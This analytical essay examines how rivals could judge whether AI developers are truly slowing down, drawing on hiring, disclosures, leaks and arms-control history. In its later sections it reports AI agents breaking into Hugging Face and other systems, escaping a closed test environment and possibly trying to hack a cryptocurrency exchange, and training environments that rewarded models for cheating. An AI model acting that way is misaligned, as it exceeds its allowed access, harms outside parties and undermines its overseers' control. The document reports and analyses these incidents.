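Job advertisements show where a company wants to grow, and they are probably the earliest hiring evidence a rival can get, because they usually appear months before a new researcher does useful work. The kinds of job matter more than the number. If a company stopped advertising for pretraining engineers but kept advertising for sales staff, it might have decided to slow pretraining, or it might just have filled the team. Advertisements are also easy to post or remove, so a company that wanted to look restrained could take down its research vacancies and recruit through personal contacts.

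Headcount measures the size of the whole company, and outsiders may get it late or wrong. *OpenAI*, an organization chart published by the news site The Information, listed more than 3,000 employees in November 2025 (Palazzolo and Muppidi, 2025). In March 2026, Fortune (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that OpenAI planned to grow from about 4,500 employees to 8,000 by the end of the year. Steady hiring would have brought it to about 5,900 by mid-July. The March version of the chart also listed roughly 4,500 (Palazzolo, Muppidi and Gardizy, 2026), but Palazzolo (2026) gave the same figure in July. A rival could have concluded that OpenAI had frozen hiring, though it is at least as likely that nobody had updated the number.

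Even an accurate total headcount is weak evidence of how much research a company is doing. Semafor's *OpenAI to nearly double headcount this year* (2026) linked the hiring plan to OpenAI's push to sell more to businesses. A company that moved compute from research to customers would need more sales and support staff, so its headcount could rise during a real slowdown.

Staff moves are more specific evidence. A rival may hear of a senior researcher's departure within days, but the reason is harder to learn. Researchers may leave a restrained company because they want to build the next model, a company with a failed project because they no longer believe in it, or a fast-moving company because they think it reckless. Fortune (2024) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, suspected some colleagues had resigned because they thought OpenAI was fairly close to artificial general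 intelligence and not ready to handle it. If he was right, a rival would have been wrong to read those departures as a sign that the research was in trouble, since they were prompted by its progress.

### When AI does much of the research

Headcount was a better guide to pace when people did all the work. By June 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's internal code. If AI writes a share s of the code, then:

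total code = code written by staff ÷ (1 − s)

Suppose each engineer writes one unit of code a month.

| Engineers | AI's share of the code | Total code per month |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0% | 1,000 units |
| 1,000 | 80% | 5,000 units |
| 800 | 84% | 5,000 units |
| 1,000 | 90% | 10,000 units |

Without AI, a company with 1,000 engineers that lost 200 of them would produce a fifth less. If AI wrote 80% of the code, raising that share to 84% would make up for the loss. If the company kept all 1,000 engineers, raising the share from 80% to 90% would double its output.

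More code does not necessarily mean faster progress. Researchers still have to decide which experiments to run on scarce chips, so losing most of its senior researchers would probably still slow a developer, though a hiring freeze might not. Headcount also would not reveal a slowdown like Anthropic's 14-day wait before using new models in research, since the same people would keep working with an older model.

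### What developers disclose about training

Developers could remove much of this guesswork for rivals by publishing figures on their research. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on whether they disclosed 100 pieces of information about their leading models. Nine of these concern compute, including how much the final training run used, how much the project used in total, including experiments, and how the company divides compute among its teams.

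| Developer | Compute items disclosed, out of 9 | Change in overall score, 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0 | −14 |
| Anthropic | 0 | −5 |
| Google | 1 | −6 |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | 1 | not scored in 2024 |
| Alibaba | 1 | not scored in 2024 |
| Meta | 2 | −29 |
| DeepSeek | 4 | not scored in 2024 |

Google, xAI and Alibaba disclosed only whose computers they had used. DeepSeek also disclosed its hardware, the length of its final training run and how it divided compute among its teams. American observers could learn more about compute from DeepSeek's publications than Chinese observers could from OpenAI's or Anthropic's.

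Only IBM and Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, disclosed how much compute they used, including for experiments, and their models were small. IBM put the total cost of one model at $10 million, including $2 million for the final pretraining run. Wan and colleagues found that the developers of the models thought to use the most compute disclosed the least.

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the average overall score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in 2025. The score fell partly because the test was harder, with 55 of the 100 items new and only nine unchanged. But companies also became less willing to take part. Only 30% of those contacted agreed to submit reports, down from 74% a year earlier. AI21 Labs published its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025.

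Even full disclosure of this kind would come too late to reveal a slowdown. The index came out in December 2025 but covered models that companies had chosen as their flagships in May, and a developer could have stopped training or doubled its efforts in between.

### Why a developer might publish less

Research papers describe work that a company finished months earlier and then allowed its staff to publish. If the papers stop, the company may be doing less research, guarding its methods from competitors or hiding a project.

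Commercial secrecy explains much of the recent silence. Fortune (2024) reported that Miles Brundage, who led a policy team at OpenAI and left in October 2024, complained that the company had placed increasingly restrictive limits on published research. Kokotajlo similarly said that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what researchers could publish. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies regard their computing infrastructure as a competitive advantage, and that copyright lawsuits discourage them from describing their training data. These reasons can apply whether or not a company is slowing down. OpenAI's transparency score fell between 2024 and 2025 even though AI progress had sped up by then.

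Researchers may also stop publishing because their work is secret, as American physicists did with nuclear fission during the Second World War. To work out why a company is publishing less, a rival could check which topics and authors have disappeared. If the company had cut back its research, it should publish fewer papers on every topic, and some of the authors should turn up at other employers. If it was protecting its methods from competitors, papers on training would disappear while papers on safety continued. A hidden project would remove much the same papers, and at most a rival might notice that some well-known researchers still worked there but had stopped publishing altogether.

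A rise in publications can also mislead. OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts, all written by one unreleased model, appeared on a single day in October 2026. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that later that month, 20 House Democrats wrote to Altman about a pause in OpenAI's training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. A rival that only counted papers would have thought OpenAI was speeding up.

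### What insiders can reveal

An employee may know whether the chips were available, whether a run had already failed when it was cancelled, and what reasons managers gave in private for cancelling it. One engineer who sees a supposedly cancelled run going ahead can expose a false slowdown. Confirming a real slowdown is harder for an insider, because a company can hide a project from most of its staff.

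Some insider accounts are directly about how fast a lab is moving. The lawmakers' letter, citing The New York Times, says that two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests, and that the executives replied that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time. The letter is from the end of October, but the employees gave their warning months before the Hugging Face break-in in July. Insiders don't leak everything. OpenAI reportedly knew for months that its agents had hijacked a German wiki site, and the public learned of it from independent researchers, according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*.

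How much a rival should infer from silence depends on how many people would know and how likely each is to talk. Suppose 200 people would have to know about a secret training run, and each has an independent 1% chance of leaking it in a year. The probability that nobody does is 0.99^200, or 13%. If nobody invents false leaks, a year of silence is therefore about 7.5 times as likely with a real slowdown as with a secret run. Over six weeks, a secret run has a 79% chance of staying secret, so silence is only about 1.3 times as likely with a real slowdown. Both ratios are probably too high, because colleagues share loyalties and fears, so their decisions to leak are not independent.

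### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On 1 October 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organization. OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. According to Chan's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Nolan cites a Bloomberg report that at least some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) describes suspected leaks of model designs.

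The researchers deny sharing confidential information outside the company. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, the evaluator OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. The three said that Balesni had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. Constantin adds that OpenAI had reportedly checked their personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the safety group Redwood Research.

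Outsiders cannot settle the dispute without seeing what the researchers shared. If OpenAI is right, it enforced an ordinary confidentiality rule, and staff who follow it have little to fear. But employees do not know exactly what the rule forbids, and many will probably avoid sharing even some of what it allows. The researchers warned in an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies on 8 October that former colleagues had become afraid to speak and work as before, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026).

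That fear would make silence less informative. If it cut each person's chance of leaking a secret run from 1% a year to 0.25%, the probability that none of the 200 leaked would rise from 13% to 61%. A year of silence would then be only about 1.6 times as likely with a real slowdown as with a secret run. OpenAI may therefore have made its future claims harder to believe, including any claim about a pause. The lawmakers asked Altman to promise not to fire employees who share safety information, and to keep the pause in place until there is independent oversight.

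### Protection under California law

In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked companies not to retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). About half of the signatories were anonymous.

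California's SB 53, a frontier AI law signed in September 2025, grants less than they asked for. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that the law protects employees who report to the government or to people inside the company with authority over the problem. According to Nolan, Charlie Bullock of LawAI told followers online that no law Bullock knew of protected disclosures to outside safety groups, and that such disclosures probably should not be protected. This view is defensible, since details of a developer's infrastructure could help a thief as well as an evaluator.

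Suppose an engineer discovers that a company is still training a model it claims to have paused. California's SB 53 forbids large developers from making materially false statements about catastrophic risks or how they manage them. If the company had said it paused to manage such a risk, the law would probably protect the engineer for reporting the lie to the state's Attorney General, but it would probably not apply if the company had given a commercial reason. The State Assembly's analysis of the bill also mentions an exemption for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

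Staff who work on critical safety incidents can also report dangers that break no law, but only if the danger comes from a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A training run would not qualify merely because it was secret. The law also does not cover contractors or outside evaluators. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, although an employee can sue for damages and, according to the California Legislature's summary, recover attorney's fees.

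SB 53 covers only developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. In January 2026, OpenAI and xAI were the only developers publicly known to qualify. Anthropic is probably covered too, because although most of its 2026 models fell below that threshold, apparently not all did. As training becomes more efficient, a developer could reach the frontier without being covered by the law.

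Even a successful insider's report may not reach a rival, because it goes to officials or managers. The Attorney General has no clear mandate to act on it unless someone has broken the law. Developers must also send summaries of their risk assessments for models used internally to the state, but these summaries are confidential.

### What competitors and foreign states can learn

Competing companies have the easiest access to insiders because they hire them. Palazzolo notes that many of OpenAI's technical staff came from companies such as Google, DeepMind, Nvidia and Meta. Applicants cannot lawfully share trade secrets, but they may still say they want to leave because their team has had no chips for months. LawAI points out that couples in the San Francisco Bay Area often both work in AI. Through contacts like these, a competitor might hear within weeks that a rival has slowed down, and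 roughly why. But people who have just left may hold a grudge, and what they know soon goes out of date.

A foreign state has fewer of these everyday contacts, but it can read the American press, including the November report on Anthropic's and OpenAI's unreleased models. It can also recruit employees as spies or intercept their messages. Someone inside a company can also record conversations. The Free Press Journal mentions the arrest of an OpenAI engineer for allegedly bugging an executive meeting room, though it is unclear whether the engineer was working for anyone else.

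Secret sources are harder to trust than job applicants, because a company can compare what several applicants say independently. The developer or its government may have found the spy and begun supplying false information. The state may also be unable to show its evidence without exposing the source, so an intelligence agency could be confident that a developer had slowed down and still struggle to persuade its own country's AI companies to do the same.

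## Arms-control cases in which rivals doubted or confirmed restraint

Governments had to judge whether their rivals were showing restraint long before AI companies did. In several of these older cases, archives, defectors and inspections have since revealed much of what was happening, so we can check which judgments were right.

### Missing physics papers in 1942

The Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov, who had helped discover in 1940 that uranium nuclei can split spontaneously, was a Red Army lieutenant in 1942 when he came across some recent foreign journals. He noticed that articles on nuclear topics had disappeared from them, according to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*. He concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on a nuclear weapon and wrote to Stalin to recommend that the Soviet Union build one too.

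Flerov was right, and he had good grounds. Fission, the splitting of nuclei, had been one of the busiest subjects in physics since its discovery at the end of 1938, and its leading researchers could hardly all have lost interest at once. But he could not tell from the missing papers how far the work had got. Since early 1939, Leo Szilard, a physicist who feared a German bomb, had been urging colleagues to withhold fission results. American physicists were holding back papers by 1940, when there was not yet much of a project to hide. The US Army did not set up its bomb project until the summer of 1942.

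The missing papers gave the Soviet government a reason to investigate Western work, but espionage supplied most of the evidence. The government recalled Flerov from the front in 1943, after its spies had confirmed that work. In October 1944, Merkulov reported in *Letter from Boris Merkulov to Lavrenty Beria* (1944) that the state security service was still gathering details about uranium research abroad.

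An AI developer that slowed its research and published less would give its rivals much the same evidence as in this case, even though nobody in this case was showing restraint.

### American biological weapons after 1969

President Nixon renounced biological weapons on 25 November 1969 and kept only defensive research, according to documents at the National Security Archive. The United States destroyed its stocks in front of American and foreign journalists and began converting its weapons laboratories to civilian use. Yet according to Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its own program at the end of 1971. A few months later, the Soviet Union signed the treaty banning such weapons. The British draft of the treaty had included on-site inspection, but the United States and the Soviet Union removed it.

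In August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, led a team of four to former American weapons laboratories that were due to become cancer research centers. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, reports that the conversion had hardly begun and that Petrovsky complained the visit was superficial. Even a thorough visit could have shown only that weapons work had stopped in those buildings.

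The best-known evidence of Soviet disbelief comes from Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat, the supposedly civilian organization that did much of the Soviet biological weapons research. In *Biohazard*, Alibek wrote, "We didn't believe a word of Nixon's announcement." An army medical unit had stayed at Fort Detrick, the center of the old American program, to work on defenses against biological attack. It kept growing and employed former weapons scientists. Alibek and his colleagues assumed that it was hiding its real purpose, as Biopreparat was. The KGB also told Soviet weapons scientists that the American program continued.

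But Alibek was commissioned as an officer only in 1975, so he can testify to what people inside the program believed, not to what the leaders thought when they expanded it. He later concluded that the most senior officials must have known the truth, because their intelligence services never found real evidence of American weapons work. Zilinskas also thinks the heads of the intelligence services knew.

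Zilinskas attributes much of the Soviet decision to domestic politics. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a leading biochemist, wanted money for modern genetics and expected the military to provide it. He supposedly said that the Central Committee would fund one weapon sooner than ten drugs. General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the existing weapons program, had to defend it against colleagues who thought it useless. Nixon's decision may at first have helped those colleagues, since the Americans had apparently concluded that biological weapons were of little military use. Smirnov probably replied that the United States had merely moved its program into companies and universities, which no visit to Fort Detrick could have disproved.

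CISSM (2013), a research center at the University of Maryland, lists another motive for the Soviet expansion, the chance to gain an advantage once the American program had ended. A leader with that motive must have believed Nixon. The expansion is therefore poor evidence that the Soviets doubted his renunciation, since they could have expanded their program whether they believed him or not.

American deception makes the case harder to judge. From about 1965, the FBI and the US Army used double agents to feed the Soviets false information about American chemical and biological research. After Nixon's announcement, they also had the agents claim that a secret offensive program continued. The rest of the government did not know. The operation ended in mid-1971, after word of it reached the National Security Council and the CIA. It is unclear whether anyone ever corrected the false claim.

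According to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012), Leitenberg and Zilinskas contend in their 2012 history that Soviet officials appear to have made more of an anthrax weapon because they wrongly believed the United States was doing the same. There is little evidence that American deception caused this belief. Leitenberg acknowledges that the available Central Committee documents never mention the American messages, but those documents date from 1986 to 1992, when officials had little reason to cite a double agent's reports from 1970. A more serious problem is that, according to CISSM, no known account of the 1971 proposal mentions the messages, and none of the former insiders had heard of them. Zilinskas also cites a secret decree of August 1967 that called for Soviet preparations to match the American program, more than two years before Nixon renounced it.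 The deception probably did not cause the Soviet expansion, but it may have helped Smirnov argue his case.

An AI company could similarly undermine its chief executive's announcement of a slowdown if its recruiters were hinting to candidates about a secret breakthrough, because rivals would hear both messages.

In December 1991 a Soviet team that included Alibek finally inspected four American sites of its own choosing. At Pine Bluff, a former weapons plant in Arkansas, Alibek found dust on the floor, cracked insulation on the waste tanks and a notebook dated 1973, which convinced him that the plant no longer made weapons. A colonel on the same team stopped the bus and climbed a water tower to check that it was not part of a weapons plant.

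The Soviet Union falsely claimed restraint while continuing its own biological weapons program. Only 30 of the 4,200 staff at Vector, a virus institute, had clearance to know that the work was offensive. Western governments had suspected a violation for years but got a detailed account only when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of another institute, defected in October 1989.

### Iraq's undocumented destruction

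After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council required Iraq to declare its prohibited weapons and destroy them under international supervision. Iraq declared only some of them. In June, inspectors photographed nuclear equipment that Iraq had kept, and Iraq then secretly destroyed part of its hidden stock. It kept no written or visual records of the destruction, and later said it had not expected to need proof. It admitted the destruction in March 1992, once the inspectors had evidence that it had held weapons back.

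The inspectors tried to reconstruct what had happened with a material balance:

unaccounted for = acquired − used − destroyed with proof

Iraq could not adequately document how many munitions it had acquired, used or destroyed. According to the Iraq Inquiry, Britain's official investigation of the 2003 war, inspectors could not verify how many Iraq had acquired and used before 1988. They could not account for about 16,000 empty munitions and 550 filled with mustard gas, mainly because Iraq had destroyed munitions in secret. A remainder like this may consist of hidden weapons or of gaps in the records, and inspectors cannot tell which from the number alone. Physical remains helped only partly. Iraq said it had destroyed about 1,000 bombs of one type, but around half were too badly damaged for the inspectors to count.

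Iraq's lies made its true statements less believable. For four years it denied having a biological weapons program, the Arms Control Association notes. It also gave a false account of how it had destroyed some launchers and coached its staff to repeat it to inspectors until August 1997, according to an inspection record at the Center for Nonproliferation Studies.

In March 2003, *Unresolved Disarmament Issues*, by the UN inspection body UNMOVIC, took 173 pages to list the open questions about Iraq's weapons. UNMOVIC had evidence that contradicted Iraq's account in only a few cases. The other questions stayed open because Iraq had no convincing evidence to offer. Governments drew different conclusions from this. France and Russia had wanted to end inspections and lift sanctions sooner, while the United States and Britain wanted Iraq to prove that its weapons were gone. The remaining uncertainty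 helped the American government make its case for war, as The Conversation's *Iraq weapons inspections* explains. After the invasion, the US-led Iraq Survey Group judged that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991.

### The Soviet pause in nuclear testing

In August 1985 the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons and invited the United States to do the same. Seismometers can detect a large underground nuclear explosion from thousands of kilometers away. Small explosions are harder to distinguish from earthquakes and background noise, so American opponents of a test ban argued that the Soviets could cheat.

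Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, proposed to test that argument. NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) describes an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences, signed on 28 May 1986, to put three monitoring stations around the main test site in each country. The Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1986) reported that the Americans had installed about a dozen devices near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan by mid-July. NRDC planned to lower better instruments into boreholes about 90 meters deep, where it expected them to detect explosions of a few tons, compared with the treaty limit of 150,000 tons. NRDC put the cost of the first year at $2.4 million.

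The stations were all near one test site, but the next alarm came from a tremor near the other, Novaya Zemlya, on 1 August 1986. Earthquakes are rare in that part of the Arctic. Smith reports in *Geosciences* that seismic recordings from the surrounding region were not enough to tell whether it was a bomb, but that data from more distant stations later showed it was an earthquake. Without the more distant data, the Soviet Union might have been blamed for a test it had not carried out.

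According to NRDC, several influential moderates in Congress saw the project as a sign that the Soviet attitude to verification might have changed. On 8 August the House of Representatives voted to cut off money for all but the smallest American tests for a year, but dropped the measure in negotiations with the Senate that autumn.

The Reagan administration wanted to keep testing nuclear weapons, and the prospect of seismic monitoring did not change that. It refused to let Soviet seismologists visit the proposed American stations unless they also watched a nuclear test in Nevada and a demonstration of the administration's preferred method of measuring explosions. van der Vink and Paine argue that opponents of a test ban misrepresented the uncertainties in seismic monitoring and then presented them as a fatal flaw. Officials also said that the Soviet Union had just finished a series of tests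 and would lose little by stopping. Seismic data could not resolve that objection, which concerned the Soviet motive for the pause rather than whether testing had stopped. The United States kept testing, and the Soviet Union resumed in February 1987.

### Applying the cases to AI

The table compares the cases on the conditions that seem to have mattered most.

| Case | Trace a rival could detect | Records | Outside access | Did the rival want to believe? |
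|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission secrecy, 1940–42 | Missing papers | Secret | None | Nobody was claiming restraint |
| US biological weapons, from 1969 | Disused plants, but research could move | Public orders and press reports | One short visit in 1972; four sites in 1991 | Supporters of the Soviet program did not |
| Iraqi weapons, 1991 | Fragments, many of them uncountable | None kept | None during the secret destruction | France and Russia more than the US and Britain |
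| Soviet nuclear tests, 1985–87 | Tremors | Continuous recordings | Resident instruments from July 1986 | Many in Congress did; the administration did not |

AI differs most from nuclear testing in the trace it leaves. Months without a suspicious tremor are good evidence that nobody has tested a large bomb, but a rival would not notice if a developer skipped a training run. In this respect AI is closer to biological weapons, since a laboratory can use the same equipment to make a pathogen deadlier or to develop a vaccine against it. However, there are fewer places to hide frontier training than a microbiology laboratory, because training needs tens of thousands of scarce chips.

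An AI developer should find record-keeping easier than Iraq did, because its computers can log every job automatically. But it has to start the logs on the first day of the slowdown and keep them nearly complete. The 818,000 H100 equivalents at Amazon's New Carlisle site supply about 820 million chip-hours in six weeks. At 4×10^14 useful operations a second per chip, a tenth of those chip-hours is enough for about 1.2×10^26 operations, more than most of the Claude models released in 2026 needed. An honest developer that could account for only 90% of its chip-hours would therefore have the same problem Iraq had with its missing shells. It would also have no fragments to dig up as evidence, and a rival could suspect it of editing the logs.

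Outside access worked best when it began early and lasted. NRDC's instruments arrived 11 months into the Soviet pause and then stayed, while Petrovsky's team visited once and the next inspection came 19 years later. The NRDC project also shows that a private group can start monitoring before governments agree on anything. But its seismologists could monitor the pause without learning how Soviet bombs worked, whereas an outsider who checks what a developer's chips are doing may learn its training methods. AI companies therefore have more reason to refuse access, and proposals for inspection between states must address the same problem.

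No amount of access would have satisfied an administration that wanted to keep testing, or a general who was trying to save his program. But both governments were divided. The seismometers gave members of Congress a new argument, while Soviet officials who doubted the value of biological weapons had little evidence to use against Smirnov. A rival AI company may be divided in the same way.

Restraint in AI is also easier to reverse than some of these acts were. The United States would have needed considerable time to rebuild its biological stockpile. A developer that has delayed a training run still has its chips and code and could start the run the next day, much as the Soviet Union could resume testing.

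## How delays at AI companies have been explained

AI companies have often delayed models or paused training, and later reporting or the companies' own disclosures have sometimes shown why. Most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves, without the archives or defectors that settled some of the arms-control cases, so some of the explanations may still change.

### Failed runs and unsuitable chips

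In April 2023, shortly after an open letter called for a six-month halt to training systems more powerful than GPT-4, Altman said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and a rival might have attributed part of the wait to restraint. But the Wall Street Journal reported in December 2024 that OpenAI had been working on the project for more than 18 months, so any restraint behind Altman's statement lasted a couple of months. The Journal also reported that at least two large training runs had fallen short of OpenAI researchers' hopes.

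Meta announced Behemoth, a very large model, in April 2025 while still training it. The Wall Street Journal reported the next month that Meta had delayed the release because its engineers were struggling to improve the model enough. Meta kept increasing its capital spending and hired researchers from competitors, so a rival watching for lower spending as a sign of a failed project would have missed this one.

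The Chinese developer DeepSeek had planned to release the successor to its R1 model in May 2025. In August, the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had tried to train the model on Huawei's chips, could not get the run to work and went back to Nvidia's. US export controls limited how many Nvidia chips DeepSeek could get, so a shortage probably led to the failure.

In July 2025, OpenAI cited safety when it delayed its open-weight model (one that anyone can download) for the second time in four weeks. Particle.news' *OpenAI Indefinitely Delays Open-Weight Model Launch* reports that Altman wanted more time to review high-risk areas because OpenAI could not take the model back once people had it. But the Chinese startup Moonshot AI had introduced Kimi K2 the same week, so OpenAI might have been trying to catch up. OpenAI released its model in early August, less than four weeks after announcing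 the delay. That was enough time for more safety tests but probably too little to make a much better model, which favours OpenAI's account.

### Claude Mythos Preview and an unseen freeze

Outsiders first learned of Anthropic's Mythos model in March 2026, when Fortune (2026) found a draft blog post about it in a publicly searchable store of almost 3,000 unpublished files. Anthropic blamed the exposure on human error. On 7 April, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reported a "striking leap" in benchmark scores. According to Axios, Anthropic considered the model too dangerous for general release because it could find and exploit security flaws, including some that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades.

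A sceptic could have attributed the delay to a disappointing model or a shortage of chips to serve it to everyone. Later events make the first explanation very unlikely. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026) reported on 28 May that Anthropic had made "swift progress" on safeguards, and the company released a safer version in June. The second explanation is harder to dismiss because Anthropic later told investors that demand had consistently exceeded its compute. Anthropic may have had a real security reason to wait and also found the delay convenient because it was short of chips.

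Anthropic kept improving its models while it withheld Mythos. By mid-August it had a more capable one, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), which cites the company's latest risk report.

Anthropic slowed some of its work that April but did not say so until 31 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that for about a month the company froze all changes to its reinforcement learning environments, the tasks and scoring programs it trains models on. It did this because it was building environments faster than it could check them, and some rewarded models for cheating. Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and took some researchers off pretraining and reinforcement learning.

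There is no sign that outsiders noticed the freeze. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, the same month, and released another model, Opus 4.8, at the end of May. A rival following the news in April would have seen the withheld release but missed the freeze, even though the freeze is more likely to have slowed development.

### OpenAI's pause after the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 9 and 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible, and OpenAI identified them as its own on 21 July. The public then learned about OpenAI's slowdown in pieces.

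| Date | What became public | What remained unclear |
|---|---|---|
| 20 July | After an earlier escape, OpenAI had paused internal access to a model built for long tasks | Whether any training had stopped |
| 21 July | New security controls were slowing research | Which research, and by how much |
| 28 July | Altman said the break-in had forced OpenAI to pause model training | Which training, and for how long |
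| 7 August | OpenAI was slowing development of a model called Astra because of its possible hacking ability | How this related to the first pause |
| 18 August | OpenAI had paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks, and its largest planned run was still on hold | When that run would start, and whether pretraining had slowed too |

Altman appears to have been the first person to mention the training pause in public, on a podcast that Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) reported the same day. OpenAI (2026) had already written on 21 July that it was imposing strict controls "at the cost of research velocity", which could have meant anything from slower computers to a complete stop. When reporters questioned OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, two days later, he avoided giving details of the incident, according to Fortune (2026).

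Some outsiders may have known about the pause privately. The security company CrowdStrike had been helping OpenAI since early in its response, including by checking what the agents had done inside OpenAI's network. METR and Redwood Research were also working with OpenAI by 29 July, although their job was to study the models' behavior. None of the three is known to have mentioned a pause before Altman did. The pause did not have to stay secret for long, since OpenAI's staff noticed the first signs of an escape only on the weekend of 18 July.

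Even Altman's statement did not reach everyone. In *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, published the day after the podcast, Forlini (2026) was still trying to infer from the shutdown of one prototype whether OpenAI had slowed or stopped any research.

The pause was also narrower than the phrase "model training" suggests. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models that the company intended to release. OpenAI had also stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or reach the internet, then restarted that work case by case. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that smaller training runs continued, as did other research and product work. A rival that had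 heard only the podcast could have greatly overestimated the slowdown.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September as GPT-6 Astra, and its score on Epoch's index was roughly in line with the company's earlier trend. The pause could still have been real, because losing two weeks would lower the score by only around half a point, less than half the usual scatter between models. The long gap before Astra is not good evidence that the pause was real, because OpenAI had already gone almost three months without beating its own best score when it disclosed its part in the break-in.

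OpenAI's new monitoring attracted less attention but may have slowed the company more. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring would add about 20% to the compute used by the models being monitored. With a fixed number of chips, those models would do about 17% less work, equivalent over a year to stopping them for almost nine weeks. OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, later said the company had also moved 5% to 10% of its computing from training to safety, according to *OpenAI Research Chief Defends Safety Record After Agent Hacks* (2026).

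OpenAI announced its second pause much sooner. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reports that an agent reached a public chatbot from a closed test environment on 20 September, and that OpenAI disclosed the escape and the pause on 25 September. Earlier that week, the research firm Transluce had reported evidence that an OpenAI agent might have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange. Outsiders could therefore detect some of the agents' activity on the internet, but they again relied on OpenAI for information about the pause.

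### Anthropic's quieter pause

*OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 19 August 2026) called OpenAI's pause a role reversal, because Anthropic had traditionally been the more cautious company in public. On 14 August, Anthropic had said that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its risk report. But Anthropic had probably already paused part of its own training. After its models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems, it stopped using higher-risk reinforcement learning environments on unreleased models for several weeks. It disclosed this on 31 August, when most of the training had resumed.

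SmarterX, a company that teaches businesses about AI, had guessed better. Its August blog post on OpenAI's pause suggested that other labs were "probably slowing down, too, just quietly", though the company does not seem to have had evidence about Anthropic in particular.

Anthropic's pause is the nearest thing so far to one leading developer slowing down after another. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that some people in the industry credited the *Pacing the Frontier* statement for both pauses. Anthropic, however, says that OpenAI's disclosure of the break-in led it to investigate its own evaluations, and that it paused because of three incidents it found there. There is no evidence that it would have slowed merely because OpenAI had.

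### What each explanation should leave behind

The table lists what a rival would typically find under each explanation for a delay, though a company may show only some of these signs.

| Evidence | Restraint | Concealment | Failure | Shortage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use of chips | Some idle, or moved to safety research or customers | Capability research continues | Busy finding the fault or repeating the run | All busy, with customers often first |
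| Chip buying | Can continue | Continues or grows | Usually continues | Urgent orders, late deliveries or too little money |
| Staff departures | People who want to build faster | People who object to the deception | Leaders of the failed project | Researchers who cannot get chips |
| Prices and usage limits | Steady, or looser if customers get the chips | Tighter if the secret work needs chips | Steady, or cheaper to keep customers | Higher prices, tighter limits, closed products |
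| Next model | Behind the old trend | Too good for the claimed pace | Late, and weak or redesigned | Improves after chips arrive |

How a company uses its chips is the best evidence for telling restraint from concealment, but a rival cannot see this without the company's help. It can see the company's prices and usage limits, which are public. A company that has moved chips from research to serving customers should be able to offer those customers lower prices or higher limits. If it tightens their limits instead, the chips have probably gone somewhere else or were never available. This is evidence against restraint, but the cause could be either a chip shortage or concealment.

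A jump in capability soon after a supposed slowdown ends can reveal that a company hid its progress. A later jump is weaker evidence. Meta's leap after a year without improving on its best model followed a failed project, though it could be mistaken for the result of a hidden one. A low score is even harder to interpret, because it could reflect restraint, failure or a shortage of resources.

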